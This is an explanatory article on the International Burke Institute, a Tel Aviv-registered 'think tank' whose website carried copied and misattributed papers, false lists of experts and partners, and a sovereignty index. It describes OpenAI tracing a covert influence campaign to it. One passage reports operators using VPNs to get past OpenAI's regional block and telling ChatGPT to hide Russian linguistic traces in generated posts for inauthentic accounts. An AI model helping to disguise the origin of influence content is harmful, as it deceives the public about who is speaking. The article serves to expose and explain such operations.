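# The International Burke Institute: its website, copied papers and sovereignty index

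## What is the International Burke Institute, and how was it exposed?

The International Burke Institute (IBI) is a self-described "expert community" that gives an address in Tel Aviv and works through a website, ibi.institute. The site carries articles on world politics, reports on individual countries, a list of hundreds of supposed experts, and the Burke Sovereignty Index, a ranking of nearly 200 countries by their supposed real independence. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced on 25 August, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), that it had banned a cluster of accounts whose users had been promoting the institute while hiding where they were. The company judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, and it found that most of the articles it sampled from the site were copies of other people's work. IBI rejects the charge. (Its statement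 in reply uses the name Burke International Institute. It is the same body.)

### Think tanks and covert influence

A think tank studies public policy and publishes its findings for people who make policy or write about it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in the United States is a well-known example, and IBI listed some of CFR's experts as its own.

Most people who use a think tank's work cannot redo it. A reporter with one afternoon to write about a country's dependence on foreign energy has no time to build a data set, so she quotes an institute that has one, and its name gives her readers a reason to believe the figure. Officials do much the same when a briefing needs a number or an outside opinion. This trust usually has a basis, because the authors sign their work and could lose their careers over it, and anyone can look up who runs the institute and what it has published before.

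Someone who wants the trust without the work can imitate all of those signs, and at least one propaganda firm wrote down why it wanted to. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) describes internal papers of the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm under US and EU sanctions for influence operations against the West. The SDA's staff had recognised that their material lacked a "legitimate information source" and a "journalistic pretext", and they proposed to found a research institute in Israel that the media could quote. A newspaper can cite a claim from an institute's study more easily than the same claim from an anonymous account. Blau found no indication in the files that the firm ever set up the institute, and nobody has proved that IBI is the one in the plan.

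OpenAI defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal who they are or what they intend. The deception concerns the source, so a foreign ministry that argues its case under its own name is not running a covert operation, however slanted the argument. Accurate articles can still serve a covert operation if they help disguise who is speaking, and much of what IBI's site carried was sound academic work by other people.

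Earlier operations in Israel borrowed credibility more crudely. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) describes counterfeit pages of the Israeli news site Walla from 2023, which had the real site's layout, a nearly identical web address and invented stories. A careful reader can spot such a counterfeit by checking the address, but a newly invented institute has no original to compare it with, so a doubter has to check its experts, articles and partners one at a time.

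### From an empty page to a busy site

Someone registered the domain ibi.institute on 22 February 2025. That July, the address still led only to a parking page, a placeholder for a domain with no website, and the institute became really active only towards the end of the summer. These dates come from *International Burke Institute*, Šlerka's (2026) investigation for the Czech outlet investigace.cz.

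It is less certain when the first articles went up. OpenAI dates the articles in its sample to between September 2025 and May 2026. For the Fortune magazine article *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) looked the site up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of web pages, and found nothing published there before October 2025. The archive saves pages at irregular intervals and could easily have missed the first few weeks. Someone may also have backdated articles, and the evidence does not show which explanation is right.

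*The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), a paper introducing the index, appeared on the preprint server of the American Political Science Association on 15 May 2026. A preprint is a research paper posted publicly before, or without, peer review, and the server's notice states that this one had not been peer-reviewed when it was posted. To a hurried reader, though, a paper on a scholarly association's server can look more credible than a page on an unknown institute's website.

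When OpenAI described the site's claims on 17 July 2026, the institute had been active for less than a year and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

### How OpenAI came upon the institute

OpenAI's inquiry began with social media posts generated with ChatGPT. Its security teams traced the posts to the accounts that had produced them, according to Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank*. The company could then read the users' prompts, which outsiders cannot see. The users wrote their instructions in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. They connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia.

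The investigators found the finished posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, which led them to the institute. Some posts were on accounts with IBI's name and logo. Others were on accounts that appeared to belong to everyday users but mainly posted IBI articles. OpenAI thinks these accounts were probably inauthentic, meaning that they pretended to belong to someone other than their operator. Many of the posts promoted articles on the same website, so the investigators reviewed 36 articles that the site linked to its experts. They found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

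ChatGPT played a smaller part in the operation than some accounts suggest. According to the introduction to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute itself, and according to Ynetnews, the operators drafted articles with it. OpenAI, which is in the best position to know, reports that its models did not generate the articles or country reports on the site. The operators used ChatGPT for promotion, generating posts, replies to other people's posts, and some logos and summaries for Telegram channels. This promotional work exposed them, because OpenAI would have had no evident reason to look at the institute if they had written their posts by hand or with another company's model.

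Outsiders can check only some of the evidence. For the Russian prompts and the VPNs, the public has little beyond OpenAI's word. The website was open to anyone, and reporters have tested parts of it themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez reached a professor on the list of experts, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, who said she had no association with the institute. Šlerka got the same answer from a vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno. The case that the institute misrepresented itself therefore does not depend on trusting OpenAI. The case that people in Russia were promoting it depends much more on OpenAI, although Brandt reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reviewed information OpenAI had shared and then took action against related activity on its own platforms.

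### The finding, and what "fake" means here

OpenAI's main finding is that people very likely in Russia ran a covert campaign to promote an institute that looked respectable because of copied and misattributed academic work and an index favourable to Russia. The campaign reached few people. OpenAI put it at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale published by Brookings that measures how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Category Three means activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching genuine audiences. OpenAI gave more weight to what the operators had built than to how many people had seen it, because they could keep using and expanding an institution with its own name, list of experts and index.

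The French newspaper Le Monde called IBI a "real-fake" Israeli think tank, which is fairly accurate because parts of it are real. The website exists, and most of the copied articles were real research. NEWSru.co.il's *The Insider раскрыл подробности российской кампании дезинформации в Израиле* (2026), citing the investigative outlet The Insider, reports that IBI has been a registered organisation in Israel since 2025. OpenAI also found online traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute in article submissions and at conferences.

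IBI had not produced most of the research it displayed, and many of its claimed affiliations proved false when anyone asked about them. At least three current and former CFR experts were on its list, and Brandt reports that none of them had ever heard of IBI. UNICEF, which the site named as a partner institution, denied being one.

"Largely" is the right word because OpenAI drew its sample from articles that the site linked to named experts, so the figure of 34 out of 36 can't be applied to the whole site. The index and the country reports, which carried most of the political message, also appear to be the institute's own work. Some of the site's texts read to OpenAI as if a Slavic speaker had drafted them and a machine had translated them.

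Calling the institute "fake" does not establish who created it. OpenAI says it cannot determine how the individuals in Israel, the institute and the operators in Russia were related. Ynetnews likewise says the evidence points to a campaign in Russia that used and promoted IBI, but does not conclusively prove that Moscow created and controlled the whole organisation.

### Since the exposure

Le Monde published its article on 25 August, the same day as OpenAI's report, and IBI answered the newspaper the next day. The Jerusalem Post quotes IBI as saying that it "strongly rejects" Le Monde's claims. IBI maintains that it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps an open-access library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution".

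A correction to the site that same week casts doubt on the last assurance, that the library had always given its sources in full. OpenAI had shown that IBI's site credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science, when three researchers had written it for the Migration Policy Institute in Washington. By 27 August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed, the site credited it to one of the three. Somebody was evidently following the coverage and updating the site.

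On 3 September CFR published the analysis by Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center. Brandt found that the website was still online, with new content being added. No individual signed IBI's denial, and the site listed no founder or leader. The statement did not mention that UNICEF had denied having a partnership with IBI, and the site continued to claim one.

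The index also kept circulating. On 14 September, almost three weeks after OpenAI's report, International Business Times published *The Burke Index* (2026), which it labelled as contributor content. The article presents the ranking as a serious attempt to measure what states can really decide for themselves, and it links to the institute's page.

investigace.cz published its investigation on 7 October, and VSquare, which covers Central Europe in English, followed with a translation a day later. Besides the early history of the domain, Šlerka reported that the index and several of the institute's studies had found their way into reputable media and academic texts, which puts OpenAI's low estimate of the campaign's reach in a somewhat different light. View counts on social media do not register a footnote. The investigation also compared the technical infrastructure of IBI with that of the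 SDA and found no overlap.

On 8 October OpenAI reported on another organisation of the same general type. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), operators in Russia appear to have controlled the Social Research Center, a self-styled research platform in Latin America, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. OpenAI believes that the centre's local employees did not know they were working for a Russian group. It rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The summary doesn't connect the centre with IBI, but it shows that people can work for such a front in good faith, which may also be true of IBI's representatives in Israel.

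The Insider's investigation followed on 22 October, five days before Israel's parliamentary election. Lyndell and Aronov describe "expert centers" without any actual expertise as a newer tactic of Kremlin-linked operatives in the country, alongside media outlets and Telegram channels. NEWSru.co.il summarised the investigation the same day. Its summary singles out IBI as one of these organisations and does not mention any closure. Two weeks earlier, Šlerka had written that the institute's website was working and still listed the vice-rector from Brno among its experts.

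## How was the website made to look like a research institute?

Until late October 2026, ibi.institute had most of what a research organisation's website normally has, including an address, profiles of scholars with photographs, and a set of famous partners. Within hours of Lyndell and Aronov publishing their investigation on 22 October, somebody turned the site into a parody underwear catalogue, according to The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026). The catalogue keeps the initials IBI, now for "Ilya Boxer Institute", and shows the head of the SDA, Ilya Gambashidze, in boxer shorts. The article does not identify the pranksters. Readers can now judge the original site only from archived copies and the accounts of people who examined it before the change.

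### The name, the address and the label

"International" suggests members in several countries and "Institute" suggests research, while "Burke" will remind many readers of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century political thinker. The web address matches the name but is not evidence of academic standing, because anyone can buy an address that ends in .institute. An American college generally needs accreditation to get one that ends in .edu.

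The institute's name was also slightly inconsistent. VSquare's *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026) reports that an Israeli NGO was registered as "The Burke International Institute", while the website used "International Burke Institute". Translation could easily explain the different word order, but it would still have hindered anyone who searched a register for the exact name on the site.

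The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* describes IBI's Tel Aviv address as a mailing address. A visitor to the website would probably picture an office with researchers in it, but a mailing address doesn't show that there is one. The visitor would also assume the work was Israeli, which probably helped IBI more, because readers who would distrust a Moscow institute's ranking of Russia have less reason to distrust one from Tel Aviv. IBI says it chose the location deliberately because Israel offers "a natural setting for independent thought, scholarly inquiry" and the critical examination of prevailing views.

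The institute's Israeli identity had some legal basis, as it was registered in Israel. VSquare and The Insider both date the registration to July 2025, when the institute's domain still led to a parking page.

Many fake organisations are not even registered. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an Atlantic Council group that studies disinformation, investigated a supposed French publisher called Courrier France 24. DFRLab's *How a forged France 24 report fueled a radioactive lie* (2025) found that the publisher's address belonged to a co-working business, its company number matched nothing in the French register, and its periodical serial number was missing from the international database. IBI would have done better on the company check because someone had registered it. But registration shows only that a legal body exists, and the registrar does not check whether the professors listed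 on its website are involved.

The label "expert community" is harder to check than an address. A university employs professors and a think tank usually appoints fellows, so an outsider can ask for the terms of the appointment. It is much less clear what makes someone a member of a "community". IBI wrote in its August statement that it "brings together researchers, experts, journalists, and authors" from different countries. Most readers would assume that those people had agreed to take part.

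The site presented the people on its profile pages as its experts, and IBI also claimed that experts had helped to make its sovereignty index. A library makes no such claims about the authors in its catalogue. This difference weakens the defence that the vague label leaves open, which is that the pages were only an index to the open-access library IBI says it keeps. Such an index would not have needed anyone's consent.

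### The people on the list

OpenAI found that the photograph on the institute's profile page for Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist, was identical to one on a 2017 page about her as a speaker, so it does not show that she knew about the profile or sent in the picture.

Most reports highlighted the names of Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist, and Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of American foreign policy. Israelinfo's *OpenAI вскрыла фальшивый «израильский институт», созданный в России*, a Russian-language report from Israel, adds Mike Pompeo, the former US secretary of state. These three agree on very little, so a visitor who saw them all on one list could reasonably conclude that the institute had no political line.

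The sources disagree about whether Fukuyama and Chomsky have denied a connection to the institute. Israelinfo wrote on 26 August that both had confirmed they never worked with IBI. A day later Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that neither had immediately answered Fortune's request for comment, and in October Šlerka wrote that neither had officially commented. Israelinfo quotes neither man, so it is safer to assume that neither has commented, though this does not confirm that either had anything to do with the institute.

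Other people on the list did answer, including the three CFR experts who had never heard of IBI. Radim Polčák, the vice-rector from Brno, did not know he was on the site until investigace.cz asked him. He told the newsroom he had "no idea what this is about".

Susan Ariel Aaronson's case shows how a listing could look convincing. She had written an article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and IBI's site carried it with a download link. A visitor would have found a real professor next to her own work in her field, with nothing to suggest that she was not a contributor. Aaronson, who helps to lead a research institute on trustworthy AI, told Fortune by telephone that the situation was "really disturbing" and was causing "substantial distrust". Quiroz-Gutierrez also mentions an unnamed author, possibly Aaronson herself, who did not know that the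 site was using her name until Fortune contacted her.

According to the same article, two of the listed experts, the Israeli political scientist Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before IBI was founded. A library may hold the work of dead scholars, but these two could not have agreed to join a community of experts founded in 2025.

In total, at least five living people on the list said they had no connection with IBI or had never heard of it, and two others listed were dead. The denials show that a name on the list was no evidence that the person had agreed to be there. We can't use them to estimate what share of the list was false, because they are few compared with the hundreds of names and weren't chosen at random. Brandt writes for CFR and reported on CFR's people, and a Czech newsroom asked a Czech professor. The denials also don't rule out that some real experts dealt with the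 institute. VSquare reports that one expert who spread IBI's material in Israeli media admitted to receiving cash, then tried to retract the admission.

### A hundred experts from fifty countries

IBI also claimed that more than 100 experts from 50 countries had worked on the Burke Sovereignty Index. This is a stronger claim than a list of names, because IBI was saying that these people had done work for it. A visitor would imagine specialists filling in questionnaires about countries they knew well.

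Even if the claim of experts from 50 countries were true, almost 150 of the nearly 200 countries in the index would have no expert of their own. A scholar in London may know a great deal about Peru, but a reader would still want to know who assessed Peru.

The website's methodology page listed indicators and data sources and described a mixture of statistics and expert judgement, but Šlerka found that it did not give the experts' answers. Without those answers, an outsider cannot tell how many experts took part or how much they affected a score.

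Šlerka adds that not all of the experts know they worked on the index, and cites the CFR experts and Polčák. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because those people were on the site's general list, which had far more than 100 names, and IBI may not have counted them among the people behind the index. Their denials make IBI's claim of a hundred experts hard to believe, but they don't disprove it. IBI could settle the matter by naming the hundred and letting reporters call them.

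### The partners

A partnership with a well-known body may add more credibility than a famous expert. One scholar can lend his name carelessly, but a visitor would assume that UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, checks an organisation before becoming its partner, and so would see no need to check it themselves.

The site listed UNICEF, the United Nations, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and conflict. All five told The Insider that they had never worked with IBI. Their denials are better evidence than those of individual experts, which came from only a handful of people on a very long list.

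Some of these claims may have an innocent origin. The World Bank and SIPRI publish statistics that anyone can download, and somebody building an index might well use them and then, out of ignorance or vanity, call the publisher a partner. The claim would still be false, and this explanation becomes weak once a supposed partner has objected. Israelinfo reported UNICEF's denial on 26 August, but the site still claimed the partnership on 3 September, although whoever ran it had by then corrected an author's name.

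### What the site left out

Brandt noticed that the website names no founder or leader, which is odd for a site that names hundreds of other people. A director could confirm that an expert has joined, explain where the money comes from and correct false claims. With no director named, a reporter could only write to the general email address. Fortune did so and got no immediate reply.

IBI's unsigned statement of 26 August had the same gap. In it, IBI argued that when third parties use or cite its publications, name or index, this "does not, in itself, constitute evidence of cooperation". That is a fair point about the accounts that promoted IBI, but it also applies to IBI's own list, because posting an article by Aaronson is not evidence that she cooperated with the institute.

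VSquare reports that the institute's founding documents list Igor Kaminnyk, an Israeli national born in Odesa, as the founder. NEWSru.co.il, summarising The Insider, calls him one of the founders, so there may have been others. The documents alone do not show that he ran the website or knew how it had acquired its experts.

The site asked visitors for donations. Israelinfo, citing Le Monde, reports that the donations were to be paid into an Israeli bank account that is also used by Dor Moriah, a registered Israeli organisation for Russian-speaking immigrants. The account does not show who had funded the institute until then. VSquare reports that the SDA's leaked plan came with a budget, but nobody has shown that this money paid for IBI.

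The long list of experts may have made it harder to notice that the site did not show who managed it. Even if every professor on the list had been a willing member, a visitor would still not have known who chose the articles or calculated the scores.

### Why borrowed names work

A sceptical visitor who looked up Polčák would have confirmed that he is a professor and vice-rector of a large university in Brno, and would probably have trusted the site more as a result. But the search would not have shown whether he worked with IBI, which only Polčák or IBI could confirm.

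Few readers will write to the people on the list to ask whether they have joined, since this takes time and may get no answer. People can't complain about being listed if they don't know about it, but with so many names, readers may assume that somebody would have complained by now. When Fukuyama and Chomsky did not immediately answer a reporter from Fortune, the reporter still could not tell whether they had joined.

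Earlier operations often invented people instead. In 2020 a Russian operation posed as a nonprofit news organisation called Peace Data and gave it fictitious editors with AI-generated photographs, as the Carnegie Endowment (2020) recounts. It also tricked real freelance journalists into writing for it. Those journalists knew they were working for Peace Data but not who was behind it, whereas Polčák and Aaronson did not know they had any connection with IBI.

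Readers can easily catch an invented editor with a search, because she has no former colleagues, no degree and no publications older than the website. A real professor has a career they can look up, so using his name works better on readers who will search but won't contact him. It works badly on a determined reporter, because the professor, unlike an invented editor, can deny his involvement. Even then the damage is limited, because each denial removes only one name from the list and hundreds remain.

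### How a reader could have caught it earlier

Readers could have made the most useful checks without OpenAI's access to the prompts. The institute's age was a good place to start. According to Ynetnews, IBI said it was founded in 2025, so a careful reader could have asked how it had already acquired hundreds of experts and the United Nations as a partner.

To check IBI's list of experts, a reader needed only an obituary for Avineri, and could have looked up the living experts on their own university pages, where academics usually mention their outside positions. One missing entry means little because people forget to update these pages, but if ten pages out of ten had left out IBI, that would have been hard to explain. Reverse image searches could have shown where the photographs came from, and searching for a sentence from one of the articles would often have led to the original. The partner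 bodies' press offices answered questions about IBI in the autumn and could have done so in the spring.

A reader who checked the Israeli register to see whether IBI was a real organisation would have found the nonprofit and might have been reassured enough to stop there. Anyone who went on to read the founding documents would also have seen Kaminnyk's name and could have asked why the website did not mention him.

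Writing to the experts was the most reliable check, and it would not have taken many emails. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people on the list had never agreed to be there. If a reader emailed five of them at random and all replied, the chance that at least one would deny having agreed would be about 97%. If only half replied, a dozen emails would give about the same chance.

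## Where did the institute's papers come from?

OpenAI sampled 36 expert-linked articles published on IBI's site between September 2025 and May 2026. Of these, 34 were copies of texts from elsewhere on the internet. Some of the originals were years old, though a visitor would probably have taken the copies for new work.

### What 34 out of 36 can show

Of the 36 articles, 34 (94%) were copies. If OpenAI had drawn them at random from everything the site linked to an expert, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 81% to 99%, which is roughly the range of true shares that could easily produce such a result. If half of the expert-linked articles had been copies, a random sample of 36 would contain 34 or more of them about once in a hundred million tries. A random sample would therefore be strong evidence that copying was the normal way of filling the experts' pages, even though 36 is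 a small number.

But OpenAI does not explain how it chose the articles, and its report does not list them. Its investigators may have started with the articles in the social media posts that had led them to the site. In that case, the sample would contain too many copies if the operators preferred to promote solid academic work, and too few if they preferred to promote pieces written for the site.

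The two exceptions make it somewhat more likely that the investigators chose the articles first and checked them afterwards. If they had collected articles because they already knew the originals, they would have had an original for all 36.

Those two articles may not be original either, because a search can miss text copied from a printed book or a paywalled journal, or translated from another language. So 34 is a minimum for the sample. However the sample was chosen, the site carried at least 34 articles from other places, which is a lot for a research institute less than a year old.

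Two news reports applied OpenAI's figure for copied articles to false bylines. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that all 34 articles were credited to the wrong authors, and Ynetnews that they had appeared under "misleading or false attribution". OpenAI says only that 34 articles were copied and that some of these had the wrong name on them. It describes two such cases and gives no total. At least one copied article, by Susan Ariel Aaronson, appeared on the site under her own name.

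### The article on Pakistan

One of OpenAI's two cases is *The China-Pakistan Economic Corridor* (Samad, 2025), a study of why a programme of Chinese-financed power stations, roads and a port did so much less for Pakistan than its supporters had promised. Yunas Samad is an emeritus professor at the University of Bradford. Cambridge University Press published the article in the journal Critical Pakistan Studies on 7 July 2025.

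Samad argues that Pakistan's elites never agreed on what the corridor was for. The army kept control of the important decisions, successive governments hid the agreements from parliament, and officials chose projects for political reasons rather than for their viability. Chinese investment is currently projected at around $62 billion, but only $25.4 billion had arrived by 2023. The port of Gwadar, the supposed flagship, brought few jobs for local people. Samad drew on fieldwork in Gwadar and on interviews in Islamabad and Lahore between 2018 and 2024 with people directly involved.

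On IBI's site, the same article appeared under the name of a professor at the University of Nottingham. OpenAI does not name the professor but says they are an expert in South Asian politics, so a reader who looked them up would have found a plausible author for an article about Pakistan.

The false byline also made it appear that a professor who had not done the research had spent six years interviewing officials in Islamabad and Lahore. A journalist with a question about Gwadar would have called the wrong university, and anyone who quoted the article would have credited the wrong person.

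The Cambridge version clearly came first, because ibi.institute still led to a parking page in the month the article was published.

Samad's article has a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reproduce and distribute the text as long as they properly cite the original. IBI could have lawfully posted all of it, without asking permission or paying, under Samad's name and with the name of the journal. Instead, the site credited another professor, which broke the licence's condition. A link to Cambridge further down the page would not have fixed this, because the page would still have named the wrong author.

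### "Kate Howell"

The other case began as *Migration Governance in Unsettled Times*, a policy brief that Benton, Banulescu-Bogdan and Hooper (2025) wrote for the Migration Policy Institute in Washington. They try to explain why rich countries that need immigrants find it so hard to run an immigration policy. They argue that visible disorder at the border pushes governments towards quick fixes, while the effects of migration last much longer than an electoral term. They recommend regular long-term planning and better coordination across government.

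The institute in Washington published the brief in April 2025. IBI's site dated it 21 January 2026 and named a single author, "Kate Howell", described as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute. The photograph showed the real Kate Howell, a professor of food science at the University of Melbourne. IBI's author therefore combined Kate Hooper's employer with Kate Howell's surname and face.

This may have been a mix-up, though that is conjecture. Someone making a profile for Kate Hooper could have got her surname wrong, searched for a picture of "Kate Howell" and used one of the results. Hooper would have been a natural choice because, according to her Migration Policy Institute staff profile, *Kate Hooper*, she is the main contact for the Transatlantic Council on Migration, the initiative for which the three wrote their brief.

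The site later changed the name on the article to Hooper, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, which also fits this explanation. But the change is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had just published the real authors' names, and anyone who wanted to make it look like the correction of a mistake would also have chosen the author named Kate.

Even if this was a mix-up, that would not help IBI much. An institute that had written to Hooper about joining its community or republishing her work would probably not get both her surname and her face wrong. Someone who worked only from web pages and never contacted her could make that mistake much more easily. Confusing two Kates also doesn't explain why IBI's version left out Meghan Benton and Natalia Banulescu-Bogdan, who are listed before Hooper on the original.

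### Copying, false authorship and translation

The problem with Aaronson's article, which had the right name on it, was that IBI listed her as an expert. Whether copying an article broke any rule depends on its licence. The licence for Samad's article allowed copying. The Migration Policy Institute offers its brief as a free download, but that alone does not give others the right to publish the text. OpenAI does not report the licences of the 34 articles, so we can't say how many IBI was entitled to reproduce.

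False authorship, or crediting a text to someone who did not write it, does harm even where the licence allows copying. The real author loses credit, and the supposed author becomes answerable for arguments they never made. In Howell's case, those arguments concern a subject far from Howell's own.

Spinellis (2025), in *False authorship*, examines an AI-generated article that had appeared under his own name. IBI's site instead put a real scholar's name on another real scholar's research. Anyone who doubts that Samad wrote the article on Pakistan can open the original on Cambridge's website. An AI-generated article has no original that could prove the fraud, so the supposed author has to persuade people that he did not write it.

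IBI's site also had texts that appear to be machine translations from a Slavic language, which is a clue to who was writing for a supposedly international institute in Tel Aviv. Translation is not evidence of copying, since many honest institutes draft in one language and publish in another. But an English translation of somebody else's Russian article is still a copy, and a search for its English sentences would not find the original, so these texts are hard to classify.

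OpenAI's finding that its models generated none of the articles is more informative about the translated texts than about the copied ones. Samad's article, for example, was plainly not written by whoever ran IBI's site or by their software. For the texts that may be IBI's own, the finding rules out ChatGPT as the author but not another company's model, because OpenAI can search only its own records.

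### The "Svetofor coalition"

The clearest sign of translation is a phrase in an article about Germany, where three parties formed a government after the 2021 election. The Week's *The traffic-light coalition* gives their colours as red for the Social Democrats, yellow for the free-market FDP, and green for the Greens. Germans called the government the *Ampelkoalition* because these are the colours of a traffic light, or *Ampel*.

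English-speaking writers usually translate the nickname or keep the German word. *The Enigma of a New German Coalition* (Monfregola, 2024) uses both "Ampel" and "Traffic Light" in the same sentence. The article on IBI's site used "the Svetofor coalition".

*Svetofor* is the Russian word for traffic light, светофор, in Latin letters. An English speaker would have no reason to use it, and a German speaker would think of *Ampel*, but it is the normal word for someone writing in Russian about German politics. The author most likely drafted the article in Russian or a related language and then ran it through translation software. The software apparently treated *Svetofor* as a proper name, perhaps because it was capitalized or in quotation marks, and so transliterated it instead of translating it. Nobody replaced it with the coalition's usual English name before the article went online.

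OpenAI concludes only that the original was probably in a Slavic language, since several have this word. The spelling fits Russian better than Ukrainian, in which a traffic light is a *svitlofor*. But even if the original was in Russian, its author may not have lived in Russia. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, and the founder listed in IBI's founding documents was born in Odesa, where many people speak Russian.

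OpenAI quotes another passage, about Germany, that may be a weaker sign of the same process. In one sentence the country is "it", and in the next "she needs politicians" who are loyal to the German people. Germany is feminine in Russian, and translation software can easily render the same pronoun as "it" or "she". By itself this would prove little, because Germany is also feminine in French and some English writers still call countries "she".

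According to Monfregola, the coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024, more than three months before anyone registered IBI's domain. The article may have been written after the collapse, or it may be older than the site, in which case somebody could have taken it from a Russian-language publication and translated it. OpenAI does not date the article or identify an original, so it is not safe to count it as IBI's own work.

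### Why fill a site with other people's work?

OpenAI thinks the copying was meant to make the site look legitimate while hiding where its content came from. Good academic work suits that purpose. A specialist on Pakistan who opened Samad's article on IBI's site would have found a serious argument based on interviews and the existing literature. The article on Germany, with its "Svetofor coalition", would have made a specialist wonder who ran the site. The site needed work of Samad's standard, and whoever wrote or translated the article on Germany evidently could not produce it.

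Copying also took very little work. Samad's interviews stretched over six years and the migration brief needed three specialists, but whoever copied these texts only had to find them, paste them into a page and add a name and a photograph. An institute with no known research staff could therefore publish on Pakistani ports and migration planning within a few months of opening.

The copied articles also had no obvious political purpose. Samad criticises Pakistan's generals and politicians, and Benton and colleagues want governments to plan further ahead. Neither argument helps Moscow much. A wary visitor who read two or three of these articles to check whether the institute had an agenda would have concluded that it didn't, and might then have trusted its sovereignty index more than it deserved.

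The copied papers made IBI's site look respectable, but other pro-Russian sites copy material to spread propaganda. One example is Portal Kombat, a network of news sites in many languages, which the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle describes using findings from VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. The network's sites publish only material copied from Russian news agencies, pro-Russian social media accounts and the websites of local institutions, much of it propaganda. Some of the wording is awkward, and there are errors from transcribing Cyrillic into Latin letters, much as on IBI's site.

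A single search can expose a copied paper. The people promoting IBI were already using ChatGPT and could have tried to generate the papers instead, which would have left no originals to find. They or their associates were willing to invent research, since Brandt reports, citing Meta, that the operators tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on academic platforms.

One possible reason for copying is that a real paper supports a real expert's profile, as Aaronson's did, whereas an invented one would have been missing from her list of publications. A wrong byline removes this benefit, because a search for the article then leads to Samad rather than to the professor from Nottingham. The wrong names therefore look somewhat like carelessness by people with many pages to fill. OpenAI's interpretation, that someone was deliberately obscuring the sources, is also possible, because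 a false byline makes a text look as if the expert wrote it for the institute. Two cases are too few to decide between these explanations, and each may be true of different articles.

### IBI's library defence

These cases can be used to test IBI's reply that it publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work with full attribution. The Jerusalem Post quotes the statement in which IBI describes the library's contents as "significant works by contemporary scholars of sovereignty".

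The institute's claim to original research has some basis. *The Sovereignty Gap* presents an index that appears to be the institute's own, and the country reports use the index's scores. But OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site had attached to its experts, and 34 of them came from elsewhere.

IBI can only explain these articles as library holdings. That explanation is not absurd, because universities and research bodies run open-access collections that consist largely of texts first published elsewhere. If IBI had presented the 34 articles as library holdings, with their authors, publishers and original dates, OpenAI would have found only an ordinary collection of other people's work.

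The defence therefore depends on IBI's promise of full attribution, which the two wrong bylines contradict. The site also dated the migration brief nine months after its publication, and the correction named only one of its three authors. Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the hour of the correction, so IBI may have made that promise before or just after somebody removed Howell's name from the page.

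The description of the library's contents also overstates their connection to sovereignty. Migration policy is related, since states claim the right to decide who enters, and a study of Chinese loans to Pakistan has some bearing on it too, but describing a food scientist as a contemporary scholar of sovereignty is harder to justify.

OpenAI has described only two wrong bylines, and nobody outside the company knows how many of the 34 articles had one. OpenAI could settle that by publishing its list. A cataloguing mistake does not normally give the wrong author a profile page with a photograph and an employer, which weakens any reply from IBI that every large catalogue contains mistakes. If IBI really had full source details for its library, it could answer the charge by publishing the authors' names and a link to the original for each article.

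## How does the Burke Sovereignty Index produce its scores?

OpenAI exposed the copied papers by finding the originals. The Burke Sovereignty Index appears to be IBI's own work, so it can't be checked that way. Checking it requires following how IBI turns facts about a country into a score, and IBI has explained only part of that process.

### How composite indices work

A composite index combines measurements of several related things into one score. Researchers can use one to rank countries on a quality like sovereignty, which, unlike rainfall, nobody can measure directly.

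The institute first chooses indicators, the things it will measure. For energy independence, these might be the share of its fuel that a country imports and the number of countries it buys from. The choice matters because a country that imports all its gas, but from six countries, will look very vulnerable on the first indicator and fairly safe on the second.

Indicators come in different units, such as dollars, percentages and numbers of soldiers, so the researchers have to put them on a common scale. A popular formula for a scale from 0 to 100 is:

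score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The country with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 100. Researchers can also set the two ends of the scale themselves, which can change a score considerably. Argentina spends 0.47% of its GDP on defence, according to Foreign Policy Blogs' *Delegated Sovereignty vs Absolute Control* (2026), a post that uses IBI's index to compare Argentina with Portugal. Argentina would score 9 on a hypothetical scale from 0 to 5% of GDP, and 24 on a scale from 0 to 2%.

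The researchers must also decide how much weight to give each indicator. Even equal weighting is a judgement, because a country's film industry might then count for as much as its air force.

The simplest way to combine the results is to average them. A strength in one area can then make up for a weakness in another, so a country with scores of 90 and 10 gets 50, the same as a country with 50 in both. Researchers who think a serious weakness should lower the score more can use the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The first country then gets 30, while the second still gets 50.

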